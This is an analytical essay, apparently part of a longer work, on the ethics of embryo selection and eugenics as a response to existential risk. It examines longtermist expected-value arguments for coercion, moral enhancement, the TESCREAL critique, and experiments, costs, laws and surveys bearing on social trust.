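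The dispute over the word "eugenics" is partly about who decides. Veit and colleagues, who use the word very broadly, would rather discuss which practices are right. They use Agar's distinction between the morally wrong, such as slavery, which is wrong in every instance, and the morally problematic, such as eugenics, which includes both good and bad practices. They think keeping the word encourages caution.

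Critics suspect it does the reverse. Melinda Hall, who wrote *The Bioethics of Enhancement* (2016), replied in *Bioethics has Always Been Eugenic* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2021) that academic bioethics normalizes both the language and the practice of eugenics. Wilson complained that Veit and colleagues set out to get beyond semantics but then relied on several conflicting uses of the word "eugenics".

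Benson-Tilsen considers his own position the opposite of eugenics. In his view, eugenicists believe that some traits are good and others bad, that these traits matter to everyone, and that "we" should therefore make sure future children have the good ones. He argues that no one should define "good" for everyone, as eugenicists would have someone do, and that each couple should decide for their own child. He calls this right genomic liberty and compares it to free speech, since the fact that some things are better to say than others does not justify a ministry that makes everyone say them.

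Under Veit and colleagues' definition, a couple who test for Tay-Sachs, a fatal childhood disease, are practising eugenics, and so is a state that pays only light-skinned parents. Benson-Tilsen's definition separates the couple from the state, and shows why the state's policy is wrong even though it forces no one. The weakness in his account is that a single standard can emerge without anyone imposing it. If advertising and gossip led nearly all parents to want the same traits, their children would be much the same as if a committee had chosen those traits. He recognises this danger, which he calls "soft eugenics", and recommends that parents keep their genetic choices private.

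### Choosing a child for humanity's sake

Existential risk gives parents a reason to use genetic selection that has little to do with their own child. Benson-Tilsen's principles seem to forbid others from pressuring parents with that reason. He holds that almost no benefit to society, however large, justifies making anyone have a particular gene, and he wants any social pressure on parents to leave out most arguments about the public good. Yet he works on intelligence amplification partly because he thinks it would make humanity safer from AI.

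He reconciles the two by hoping for the public benefit without steering anyone towards it. Scientists would develop the technology, the state might subsidise it neutrally, and parents would choose. If most parents cared only about avoiding heart disease, he would have to accept that. A campaign urging couples to select for intelligence so that humanity survives would fit his own description of eugenics, even if it used only posters.

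Such a campaign would make the child partly a means to a public goal. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person *merely* as a means, which leaves room for mixed motives. In 2000 a Colorado couple had a son, Adam Nash, after selecting an embryo that was free of his sister's deadly blood disorder and matched her tissue type. Doctors treated her with blood from his umbilical cord. His parents could love him for himself and also be glad that he helped his sister. Governments likewise pay for schools partly because the economy needs skilled workers, and few people think this wrongs the pupils.

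But Adam Nash had done what he was selected for on the day he was born, when his cord blood was collected for his sister, and a pupil encouraged to study chemistry can lose interest in it. People might expect a child selected to help save humanity to work at it for her whole career, and think her ungrateful if she became a florist instead. Even if her parents never told her why they chose her embryo, she would grow up seeing the posters promoting selection for that purpose. The non-identity problem does not excuse these expectations, because they are placed on someone who already exists.

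Public goals could also change which traits parents choose. Agar writes that a programme that respects a child's possible life plans would not enhance abilities to suit someone else's plan. Selecting for intelligence can pass this test, since intelligence is useful in most lives and any benefit to humanity would be a by-product. Selecting for cooperativeness is more doubtful where cheats prosper. Parents who chose a very trusting child for the world's sake might pass over an embryo with better prospects. Procreative altruism could require this kind of sacrifice, which Sparrow regards as a return to the old eugenics.

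Appealing to humanity's survival also weakens the position of parents who decline selection. If selection is a private matter, their refusal harms nobody, but Sparrow describes a case in which it would. Suppose certain genes give children strong but incomplete resistance to a dangerous infection. An epidemic among children without those genes would also threaten the children who have them, so a law requiring selection might be justified if selection were cheap. Someone who believes that limited intelligence endangers humanity could make a similar argument for requiring selection for intelligence.

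The comparison is weak for any one couple. An infected child can pass a disease to a classmate, but in a country with 3.6 million births a year, a couple who forgo a four-point gain lower the average of that year's children by about a millionth of a point. Advocates could reply that refusals add up, as carbon emissions from car journeys do. Governments tax petrol partly for that reason, and the equivalent policy would be a tax on conceiving a child without IVF.

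## Can the risk of extinction justify a eugenic programme?

A tax on conceiving a child without IVF would seem outrageous in ordinary times, but its defenders could reply that a threat of extinction changes what governments may do. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, so even a small reduction in its probability might outweigh serious wrongs to people today.

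The argument's main premise comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's early claim that, for some utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Leading longtermists do not propose compulsory eugenics, but it is fair to ask what stops their premise from supporting it.

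### The expected-value calculation

Bostrom estimates that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 human lives, even if people never settled space. Suppose a government could reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million by forcibly sterilising 70,000 people, about as many as American states did. The expected benefit would be 10^16 × 10^−6, or ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Even if each sterilisation were as bad as a death, the expected benefit would be over 140,000 times the harm.

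This calculation assumes that the programme cannot make extinction more likely. But enhanced people might speed up dangerous AI research, and a state that controlled reproduction might become a permanent tyranny. Let *N* be the number of lives at stake. The programme has a chance *p* of lowering the risk by *b* and a chance *q* of raising it by *h*, so the expected gain is

*N* × (*pb* − *qh*).

The table uses 10^16 lives and assumes that the programme would change the risk by one in 100,000 in either direction.

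| Chance it lowers the risk | Chance it raises the risk | Expected gain in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10 billion |
| 10% | 5% | 5 billion |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 11% | −1 billion |

A larger future does not make the programme more likely to be worthwhile, because the size of the future, *N*, multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. The answer depends on whether the expected benefit, *pb*, is greater than the expected harm, *qh*, and nobody can estimate the effects of a breeding programme well enough to distinguish a 10 percent chance from an 11 percent one.

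In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider a similar doubt about spending on AI safety, and think it would be too pessimistic to insist that such spending is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view is reasonable for research aimed directly at safety, but less so for a programme that would also produce more people able to build dangerous AI. They also imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have foreseen the benefits of science and might have spread Christianity by violence instead. They conclude that people should still act on their best estimates, but the example gives anyone planning irreversible coercion a good reason to distrust those estimates.

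The figure of 10^16 lives may also be much too high. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing extinction risk, partly by ignoring later risks. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century, and each century carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect about ten more, or 100 billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million would then save 100,000 lives in expectation. That is still more than 70,000, but modest doubts about whether the programme works would reverse the result.

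### Four conditions for an emergency measure

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966, lets governments suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it never permits torture. Law and public-health ethics commonly set four conditions for emergency measures: the measure must work, milder measures must be insufficient, the harm must be proportionate to the benefit, and something must limit the power the measure creates.

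Far more people would use embryo selection if it were compulsory. But even universal selection would raise a generation's average IQ by only about four points, decades from now, and there is little evidence that a shift of this size would lower the risk of extinction.

The necessity condition is even harder to meet. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If they are right, that money would do ten times as much good as the imaginary sterilisation programme without violating anyone's rights. A government that wanted higher average ability could also start with iodine, lead removal and schooling.

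To judge proportionality, a government has to compare a measure's harm with its expected benefit, because almost any harm looks proportionate beside extinction itself. But this comparison does not constrain someone who accepts the figure of 10^16 lives, since ten billion expected lives still far outweigh 70,000 sterilisations. The condition constrains them only if they also think that some harms to individuals cannot simply be added up and outweighed.

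An emergency measure should end with the emergency, but existential risk has no obvious end, so limits on power are difficult to set. Rakić and Ćirković warn that the longer a mechanism of repression lasts, the more likely it is that someone will use it disastrously. If the probability were 1 percent a year, the cumulative probability would be 22 percent after 25 years, about one generation, and 63 percent after a century. They also fear that a government could use genetic screening for jobs to suppress dissent, and that better surveillance could make a future totalitarian state more stable than any in the past.

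Private embryo selection and school meals do not have to meet these conditions, because they do not suspend anyone's rights. They need only the ordinary justification for a medical service or a public expense.

### Rights, consequences and moral uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option, provided that it requires no great personal sacrifice and breaks no serious side-constraint. A side-constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to people, even for a good end. Forced sterilisation breaks one, so their principle does not recommend it.

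High enough stakes might still override the constraint. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell, points out that moderate believers in rights allow this for even the most serious constraints. If they measure the stakes in expected lives, ten billion could be enough.

Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* gives people who believe in rights a way to resist this justification. It discusses a well-known case in which a man, Jones, is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers would miss the game. Mogensen accepts that with enough viewers the outcome in which Jones suffers may be better, but he denies that we would then have to leave him there. On this view, a great many small benefits cannot override one person's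 claim to avoid a grave harm.

A woman facing sterilisation could make the same argument. She is certain to suffer a serious loss, while the programme would raise each possible future person's chance of living by only one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would have excused a Briton from fighting in the Second World War, because one soldier makes only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects. This is a good objection to people who refuse to make sacrifices themselves, but it is weaker as a defence of harming someone else. Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to attack such views than to accommodate them.

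Consequentialists cannot rule out sterilisation in principle, because they would support it if it had the best results. But they would have to count the victims' suffering, the chance of backfiring and the good that the same money could do elsewhere. They would also have to allow for their own mistakes. Brennan observes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that a person who believes a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right.

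Suppose that one in 10,000 proposed atrocities would be for the best, and that a careful government always recognises that one and wrongly approves only 1 percent of the others. It will approve about 100 unjustified atrocities for each justified one. A consequentialist therefore has a strong reason to support a firm rule against all atrocities. However, someone who believed the justified atrocity would save 10^16 lives might accept the hundred unjustified ones, unless they also risked ending humanity.

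People who are unsure which of these moral views is correct can average over them, weighting each by its probability. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to the view that only expected lives matter, and a 90 percent chance to the view that each forced sterilisation is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Ten percent of ten billion is a billion, while 90 percent of 70 million is 63 million. The average favours the programme by about 16 to one, although the person thinks it is probably a terrible wrong. If the second view instead treated forced sterilisation as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance that it was correct would forbid the programme. The result of averaging can therefore be determined by the theory with the largest numbers, even when that theory is unlikely to be correct.

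Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed instead imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and vote, so the far future carries weight but doesn't settle every question. For example, delegates who care most about rights could block compulsion, and those who care most about the future could ask for a large AI safety budget in return.

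### Compulsory or voluntary moral enhancement?

The current debate about compulsion concerns moral bioenhancement. In 2008, when Persson and Savulescu still favoured compulsion, they compared moral enhancement to education and fluoride in the water.

Rakić and Ćirković think that preventing existential catastrophes seems to require strong global surveillance and coordination. A basement laboratory where someone could build a dangerous virus, for example, is much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons site. They fear that humanity will have to choose between extinction and totalitarianism, and offer voluntary moral enhancement as a third possibility. It should encourage people to think about the long term and respect one another's liberty. They reject compulsion because they count the loss of freedom as a degree of existential harm in itself.

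Rakić and Ćirković claim only that voluntary enhancement might significantly lower the risk of extinction. Their proposal would do little to stop someone who wants to release a virus made in a basement laboratory, since that person will not volunteer.

Rakić and Ćirković also defend creating "post-persons", who would have better moral judgement than people have now and would always act on it. Agar had warned that such beings might sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, much as people experiment on monkeys. Rakić and Ćirković think this unlikely, but they add that if post-persons did decide to wipe out ordinary people, the decision would be morally justified, because post-persons make better moral judgements by definition. But nobody could check whether real enhanced people met the definition, and a group that wrongly believed in its own moral superiority could use the same argument.

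In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), the philosopher Émile Torres took a different position, arguing that the treatment should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public, since it could make some dangerous people more dangerous. The effect of a voluntary programme would depend on who volunteered. Suppose 150 people want to destroy humanity out of hatred and 50 want to do so out of compassion, to end all suffering. Each poses one unit of danger, for a total of 200. The treatment halves the danger from a hateful person but doubles it from a compassionate one.

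If everyone has to take the treatment, the total falls to 175 (75 + 100). If it is voluntary, the compassionate people may all accept it and the hateful ones may all refuse, which raises the total to 250 (150 + 100). Partial uptake is then worse than treating everyone or no one. But if there were 100 people of each kind, compulsory treatment would also raise the total to 250, and withholding the treatment from everyone would be safest.

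The example leaves out any benefit from the millions of harmless people who might volunteer. A voluntary programme could still lower the risk if it made them better at noticing plots or keeping agreements. A compulsory programme would also have to cover every country, including those that shelter terrorists, and a world government able to enforce it would have the power that Rakić and Ćirković fear.

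### Does concern about AI inherit eugenic thinking?

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Torres, argues that the push to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Torres is a former longtermist who became one of longtermism's best-known critics. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one family of ideas. Most of these concern either transforming human beings through technology or protecting a vast future.

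Their historical claim has some clear support. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they trace all seven movements to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Julian Huxley, who signed the Geneticists' Manifesto, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The link is weaker for some of the other movements. Many effective altruists, for instance, began by looking for the best ways to help the world's poor.

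Gebru and Torres also claim that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. Their evidence includes offensive statements by leading figures and a preoccupation with IQ. Such statements show that some influential people hold these attitudes, but showing how common they are would take a survey. *Whose Safety?* (2026) develops this claim, arguing that the "humanity" in these visions of the future does not really include Black and marginalised people. The expected-value formula counts every life equally, but someone would still have to decide whose reproduction a programme controlled, and North Carolina's officials chose a disproportionate number of Black women.

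This history does not settle whether present arguments about extinction are valid. Fisher developed much of modern statistics while campaigning for eugenics, and his methods still work. But the history is a reason to check the premises that earlier eugenicists got wrong, such as the belief that officials can tell who is unfit. Gebru and Torres's objection to AGI itself does not depend on eugenics either. They argue that engineers cannot test a system for safety if it is supposed to do everything.

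Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label draws attention to assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, but complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs it covers as holding them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development, for example, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that anyone can discredit an idea by putting it in an arbitrary group with bad ones. These are good replies to guilt by association, but they do not answer Torres's separate worry about what longtermists might be willing to do.

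### Where the reasoning stops

Brennan quotes Torres asking, if the end is paradise, "what exactly is off the table for protecting and preserving this end?" The simple calculation rules nothing out, because a harm equal to *H* deaths is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability of extinction by more than *H*/*N*. With *N* = 10^16 lives at stake, killing a million people would be worthwhile if it lowered that probability by more than one in ten billion, and killing a billion people if it lowered it by more than one in ten million. No evidence could confirm or rule out effects that small, so a determined planner could always claim that the figures justified the next step.

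Governments could even use the same stakes to justify opposite programmes. One might force couples to select for intelligence because it expected a more intelligent population to make AI safer, while another might forbid gifted people to have children because it expected such a population to build dangerous AI sooner.

Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument justifies atrocities. They think that the most serious moral constraints may be absolute or nearly so, and that almost any long-term good can be achieved without breaking them. They say that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Reducing the risk of extinction probably doesn't require a eugenic programme either, given the alternatives. But their claim allows for exceptions, and frightened governments are likely to believe that their own situation is one.

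Another reply is that people should ignore tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways the case for longtermism could fail, but they think it has implications that are hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the last and a far larger prize. They show that anyone with consistent preferences who refuses the final gamble must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny fall in the odds. Greaves and MacAskill add that a society can often change the risk by more than one in a million, which is about the risk of cycling 35 miles, and few people think it fanatical to wear a helmet.

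According to Brennan, longtermists handle the problem in practice by "getting off the crazy train", their term for refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan thinks this is sensible because human reasoning is fallible. Brennan also finds little evidence that longtermists have acted on their more extreme thought experiments. Large funders spread their money between present and future people, and the movement condemned the fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most prominent donors. But Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop following an argument, and that people become uncomfortable when asked how they chose theirs.

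Governments could decide which measures to forbid before calculating their benefits. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids torture even when the life of the nation is at risk, so no official has to estimate how many lives an exception might save. A similar rule against forced sterilisation and compulsory embryo selection would still let governments spend as much as they liked on preventing extinction.

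## Could such a programme weaken cooperation?

Even a voluntary programme could make people less willing to trust one another. In experiments at Warwick and Heidelberg, more able groups of students usually cooperated more, but the students didn't know their partners' test scores. In ordinary life people often know or guess who is clever, and they might also learn whose parents had selected an embryo.

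### When players can see each other's scores

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the effect of this knowledge. They gave 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt up to 30 minutes to complete a 36-pattern Raven test. They never called it an intelligence test, but warned everyone that other participants might later see the scores anonymously. Each person then played one of three games 26 times, with a new random partner each time and the same chance of continuing as in the main Warwick experiment.

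In some sessions, the screen showed the player's own score on a line from 0 to 36, along with a short range that had the partner's true score at one end. In the other sessions, that part of the screen was blank. The researchers always paired people with different scores.

A hundred people played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as at Warwick. When scores were visible, players were about 12 percentage points less likely to open a game by cooperating. The drop was clearest among the higher scorers in each pair, at 12.5 percentage points. The lower scorers changed less, so they more often cooperated with someone who defected and earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds. The higher scorers did not earn significantly more.

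Each extra point of difference between the two scores cut the higher scorer's odds of cooperating at the start by a further 19 percent. There was no reliable effect when the scores were nearly equal. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that higher scorers doubted whether their partners understood the long-term harm of defecting.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because people in the same session influence one another and there were only six sessions of this game. Estimates of the strategies people followed are also hard to reconcile with a 12-point drop. In the first half of the sessions, about 87 percent of higher scorers with hidden scores followed a strategy that starts with cooperation, compared with about 86 percent of those with visible scores. These estimates have wide margins of error, however.

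The other two games were versions of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. They can share the gains equally by taking turns. In the milder version, which 170 people played, the player who got their way earned 48 points and the other earned 25. When scores were visible, higher scorers insisted on their favourite about six percentage points more often, and pairs matched about five percentage points less often. As a result, lower scorers got their way less often, but higher scorers did not get theirs more often.

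Many people with mid-range scores scored higher than one partner and lower than the next. When they could see the scores, they were about nine percentage points more likely to insist on their favourite against a lower scorer than against a higher one. Their rank within the pair changed their behaviour, even though their ability stayed the same.

In the harsher version, which had 160 players, the player who gave way earned only 12 points. Making scores visible had no significant effect on how often pairs matched, and lower scorers got their way about five percentage points more often. The researchers think that lower scorers refused such a bad deal and that higher scorers expected them to. In both versions, the differences in strategy shrank in the second half of the session, as players learned from experience.

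### From test scores to enhanced people

Someone born from a selected embryo would have a label rather than a visible test score, and the experiment did not test labels. Still, its results suggest that distrust might begin with enhanced people trusting ordinary people less. Sparrow had a similar fear, that morally enhanced citizens would cooperate only with one another. The Heidelberg study of mixed groups found that low scorers gained the most from able partners, and such distrust would threaten that benefit.

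The players also knew nothing else about their partners. A colleague of ten years has a track record, which is better evidence of trustworthiness than any test score, so the experiment is more relevant to first meetings and negotiations between strangers.

### Rich families first

A label would divide people more sharply if it coincided with wealth. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, reports that Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo, on top of about $15,000 for a round of IVF. A couple with five embryos would therefore pay about $27,500. Nucleus Genomics sells a package of IVF and screening for about $40,000. Insurance does not cover the screening, according to *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an ethics committee opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM).

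Few people seem willing to pay that much. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, surveyed more than 1,400 American adults. Even if someone else covered the IVF, those with any interest in screening would pay a median of $1,000, which is less than Orchid charges to test one embryo.

Selected children would therefore grow up mostly in rich neighbourhoods and attend expensive schools. One participant in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum worried about children who have rich, driven parents and have been "taught about their superiority to ordinary humans from birth". Their actual genetic advantage would be small compared with the other advantages such parents buy. However, it might damage trust more than tutoring does, because people can tell themselves that a genetic advantage is part of who they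 are.

Ranking embryos could also cause trouble within families. ASRM warns that parents who use their best-scoring embryo first may come to see their younger children as inherently less healthy.

### Rivalry between countries

Another participant in the forum discussion, who posts as titotal, imagined that Bulgaria embraced genetic enhancement and Romania banned it. He expected Bulgarians to look down on Romanians and treat them as inferior, because in his reading of history, believing that another group is genetically inferior has nearly always led to discrimination and atrocities.

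Riccardo Zucco feared a race in which dictatorships imposed traits that made their countries more competitive and democracies then felt forced to make some enhancements compulsory. This would be another collective action problem.

Fear of a rival's programme could arise decades before selection gave any country an advantage, because governments react to what they believe about their rivals. In 1960, American politicians campaigned on a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist. Embryo selection would be harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because it takes place in ordinary clinics and leaves no visible trace in the child. Two countries trying to agree on limits for AI would then have another reason to distrust each other.

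Benson-Tilsen, who had started the discussion under the name TsviBT, replied that dictatorships could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing, but as far as he knew, none did. He thought that controlling reproduction would take mass violence. He conceded that the temptation would grow as the technology improved, and he proposed international rules, such as a ban on coercing anyone to have children with certain personality traits. He also wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first, to set a good example. But a rival government might see an American lead as the start of the race that Zucco fears.

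### Control over which traits are promoted

Companies already influence parents through the traits they choose to score. For example, a sample report that D'Agostino found on Nucleus's website listed a child's likely IQ as "+2 points". Offering scores like this favours traits that help the individual child.

Governments might want to select for obedience. Benson-Tilsen would oppose any work on a polygenic score for obedience, but he admits that scores for other traits could be somewhat correlated with it. Scientists could keep their findings private or refuse to build such a score, and he hopes that professional norms would help. This protection is weak where the state employs the scientists.

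Even well-meant control could arouse suspicion. Zucco suggested that a charity might offer free cognitive enhancement on condition that people also accepted moral enhancement, though he acknowledged that it is hard to settle who would define moral improvement. Poor families would face that condition, while rich families could pay for cognitive enhancement alone, so people could come to believe that the rich distrust the characters of the poor.

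### Would broad access blur the divide?

In his main reply to titotal, Benson-Tilsen argues that selected children would vary so much in ability and background that no clear line would separate them from others. He also wants the technology to be cheap, legal and available to everyone, so that no small class can keep it to itself.

The argument about overlap depends on the size of the gain. Suppose IQ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 among both selected and unselected people, and selection raises the average by *g* points. The IQ difference between a random person from each group then has a standard deviation of 15√2, or about 21.2. The chance that the selected person scores higher is Φ(*g*/21.2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

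| Average gain | Chance that a selected person outscores an unselected one | Unselected people above the selected group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 57% | 39% |
| 15 points | 76% | 16% |
| 30 points | 92% | 2% |
| 50 points | 99% | 0.04% |

With today's embryo selection, the label would reveal almost nothing about a person's ability. With the gains of 30 to 50 points that Benson-Tilsen hopes will help against AI, the groups would overlap little. His reply is therefore strongest for today's embryo selection, which would help least against AI. Lambrecht's players trusted one another less as the visible gap between their scores widened, even though the scores formed a continuous range. Trust might therefore still fall if parents chose gains of many different sizes and so filled in the space between the groups.

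Broad access would require much lower prices and scores that work equally well for every ancestry, which current scores do not. Parents would also have to want selection, or the divide would be between families who accepted it and families who refused. Nobody already born could benefit, so even if everyone gained access on the same day and used it for large gains, the next generation would be much more able than its parents.

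Overlap in ability has not prevented prejudice in the past. Officials sterilised people of ordinary ability as "feeble-minded". IVF offers a more hopeful precedent, since more than ten million people have been born through it since 1978 and they have not become a separate caste. But most parents used IVF because they could not otherwise have a child, and clinics did not advertise it as a way to have a better child.

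### What the law allows

American parents can buy predictions that British clinics are not allowed to use. Furrer and colleagues write that the United States does not regulate which outcomes companies may screen for. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that would have let it regulate tests designed and used within a single laboratory. A federal court in Texas ruled on 31 March 2025 that the agency had no such authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025). The FDA has since rescinded the rule.

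Companies still face some scrutiny. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a fragmented system of federal agencies, state laboratory regulators, accreditation bodies and insurers. These bodies can act against careless laboratory work or misleading advertising, but that is different from deciding which traits parents may select. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls federal oversight inadequate and urges Congress to step in.

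British law permits embryo testing only for listed purposes. To test for a disease, a clinic needs evidence of a particular risk of a serious condition, usually because it runs in the family. Peter Thompson is chief executive of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates British clinics. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, he explains that polygenic screening meets none of these purposes. He adds that a clinician who knowingly follows a patient's preference based on test results from abroad would also be breaking the law.

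Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* points out that a clinic cannot easily enforce the rule if a couple ask for a particular embryo without giving their reason. Cristina Hickman, who founded a London fertility clinic, doubts that a judge would make a patient accept a different embryo from the one she wanted. Thompson says that data protection law gives couples no automatic right to the raw embryo data, while Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P in the UK the public needs more from the HFEA* argues that patients generally do have a right to genetic data linked to them. These workarounds narrow the gap between permissive and restrictive countries, but mainly for couples who can afford an American company.

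Singapore, which once offered graduate mothers incentives to have more children, does not permit polygenic embryo screening, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*. The article cites evidence that clinics in China have used it.

Professional bodies are more cautious than American law. ASRM would allow screening only in research that an ethics board supervises, and says that the American College of Medical Genetics (ACMG) and two European societies also consider clinical use premature. ASRM gives the example of type 1 diabetes, where a 35 percent reduction in risk sounds impressive but amounts to only 0.12 percentage points because the disease is rare. This advice is not binding. ACMG's own statement, *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection*, encourages doctors to record their reasons for using a test whether or not they follow the statement.

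### What the public would accept

In a survey by Furrer and colleagues, 77 percent of American respondents approved of choosing embryos for physical health, but only 37 percent approved of screening for intelligence, with another 23 percent unsure. About 30 percent said they would probably or definitely consider IVF just to get access to screening. The sample was 57 percent liberal, so it may not reflect the whole country.

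An earlier survey of 6,823 Americans asked whether respondents would screen their embryos for educational attainment if they were already having IVF and the screening was free and safe. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that 38 percent said they would be more likely than not to use it.

People may care about such traits more than they admit. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026) asked roughly half of 1,467 Americans which tests they would want. The other half received genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one from each pair. The table uses figures from the University of Oxford's press release about the study, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*.

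| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in the chance of choosing an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were less willing to test for antisocial behaviour than for low IQ, but once they had the information, they were slightly more likely to avoid antisocial behaviour than low IQ. This is weak evidence that parents would select for cooperativeness. The same experiment with 623 people in China gave similar results. But all the choices were hypothetical, and the descriptions made predictions about behaviour look much more reliable than they are. Support was higher than in surveys about selecting for high intelligence, possibly because the questions were about avoiding low IQ.

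People who approve of embryo screening may still have concerns about it. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), from the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, reports that four in five American voters had at least some concerns about its future. Opinion also differs between countries. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports that 55 percent of Muslim undergraduates surveyed at one Malaysian university opposed polygenic screening and 21 percent favoured it. These students cannot represent the whole country, but differences this large make it unlikely that all governments will adopt the same rules.

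### A dispute about the debate itself

Just proposing enhancement can divide people who would otherwise work together. In March 2026, Benson-Tilsen asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, to treat intelligence amplification as a serious cause. A member who posts as huw objected that the forum had held this debate many times, and wrote that he was tired of "having to write this comment every 6 months". He argued that reopening it undermined colleagues working on health in poor countries and drove away people from groups that eugenicists had persecuted. Because of that history, he thought the debate did harm even if nobody mentioned racial differences, and he doubted that anyone in the movement had the tact to avoid it.

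Benson-Tilsen answered that a pluralist, egalitarian and anti-racist version was possible. It would offer tools to individual couples and have no role in immigration policy. He wanted disability groups and other critics to help shape it. But he accepted that even if a movement supporting such work was not practising eugenics, newcomers could not easily tell. He invited people put off by the subject to talk to him, though he recognised that most might not want to.

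Benson-Tilsen's reply is about what the programme would do and doesn't address huw's complaint about the effects the discussion was already having. Neither offered evidence of how many people had left or stayed away. Forum members gave the reply more votes than huw's comment, but those votes exclude anyone who had already left over such debates.

Benson-Tilsen wants to offer the technology to the public as a way for parents to have healthy and capable children. But he insists on being equally open about his concern with AI, because people could reasonably feel deceived if they learned of it later.

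Another member, Tyler Kolota, said that a charity, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, could raise IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen called this fantastic if true, but replied that the world particularly needs more exceptionally able people and that "You can't double-remove lead from the environment". Nobody in the discussion suggested that removing lead would drive people out of the movement.
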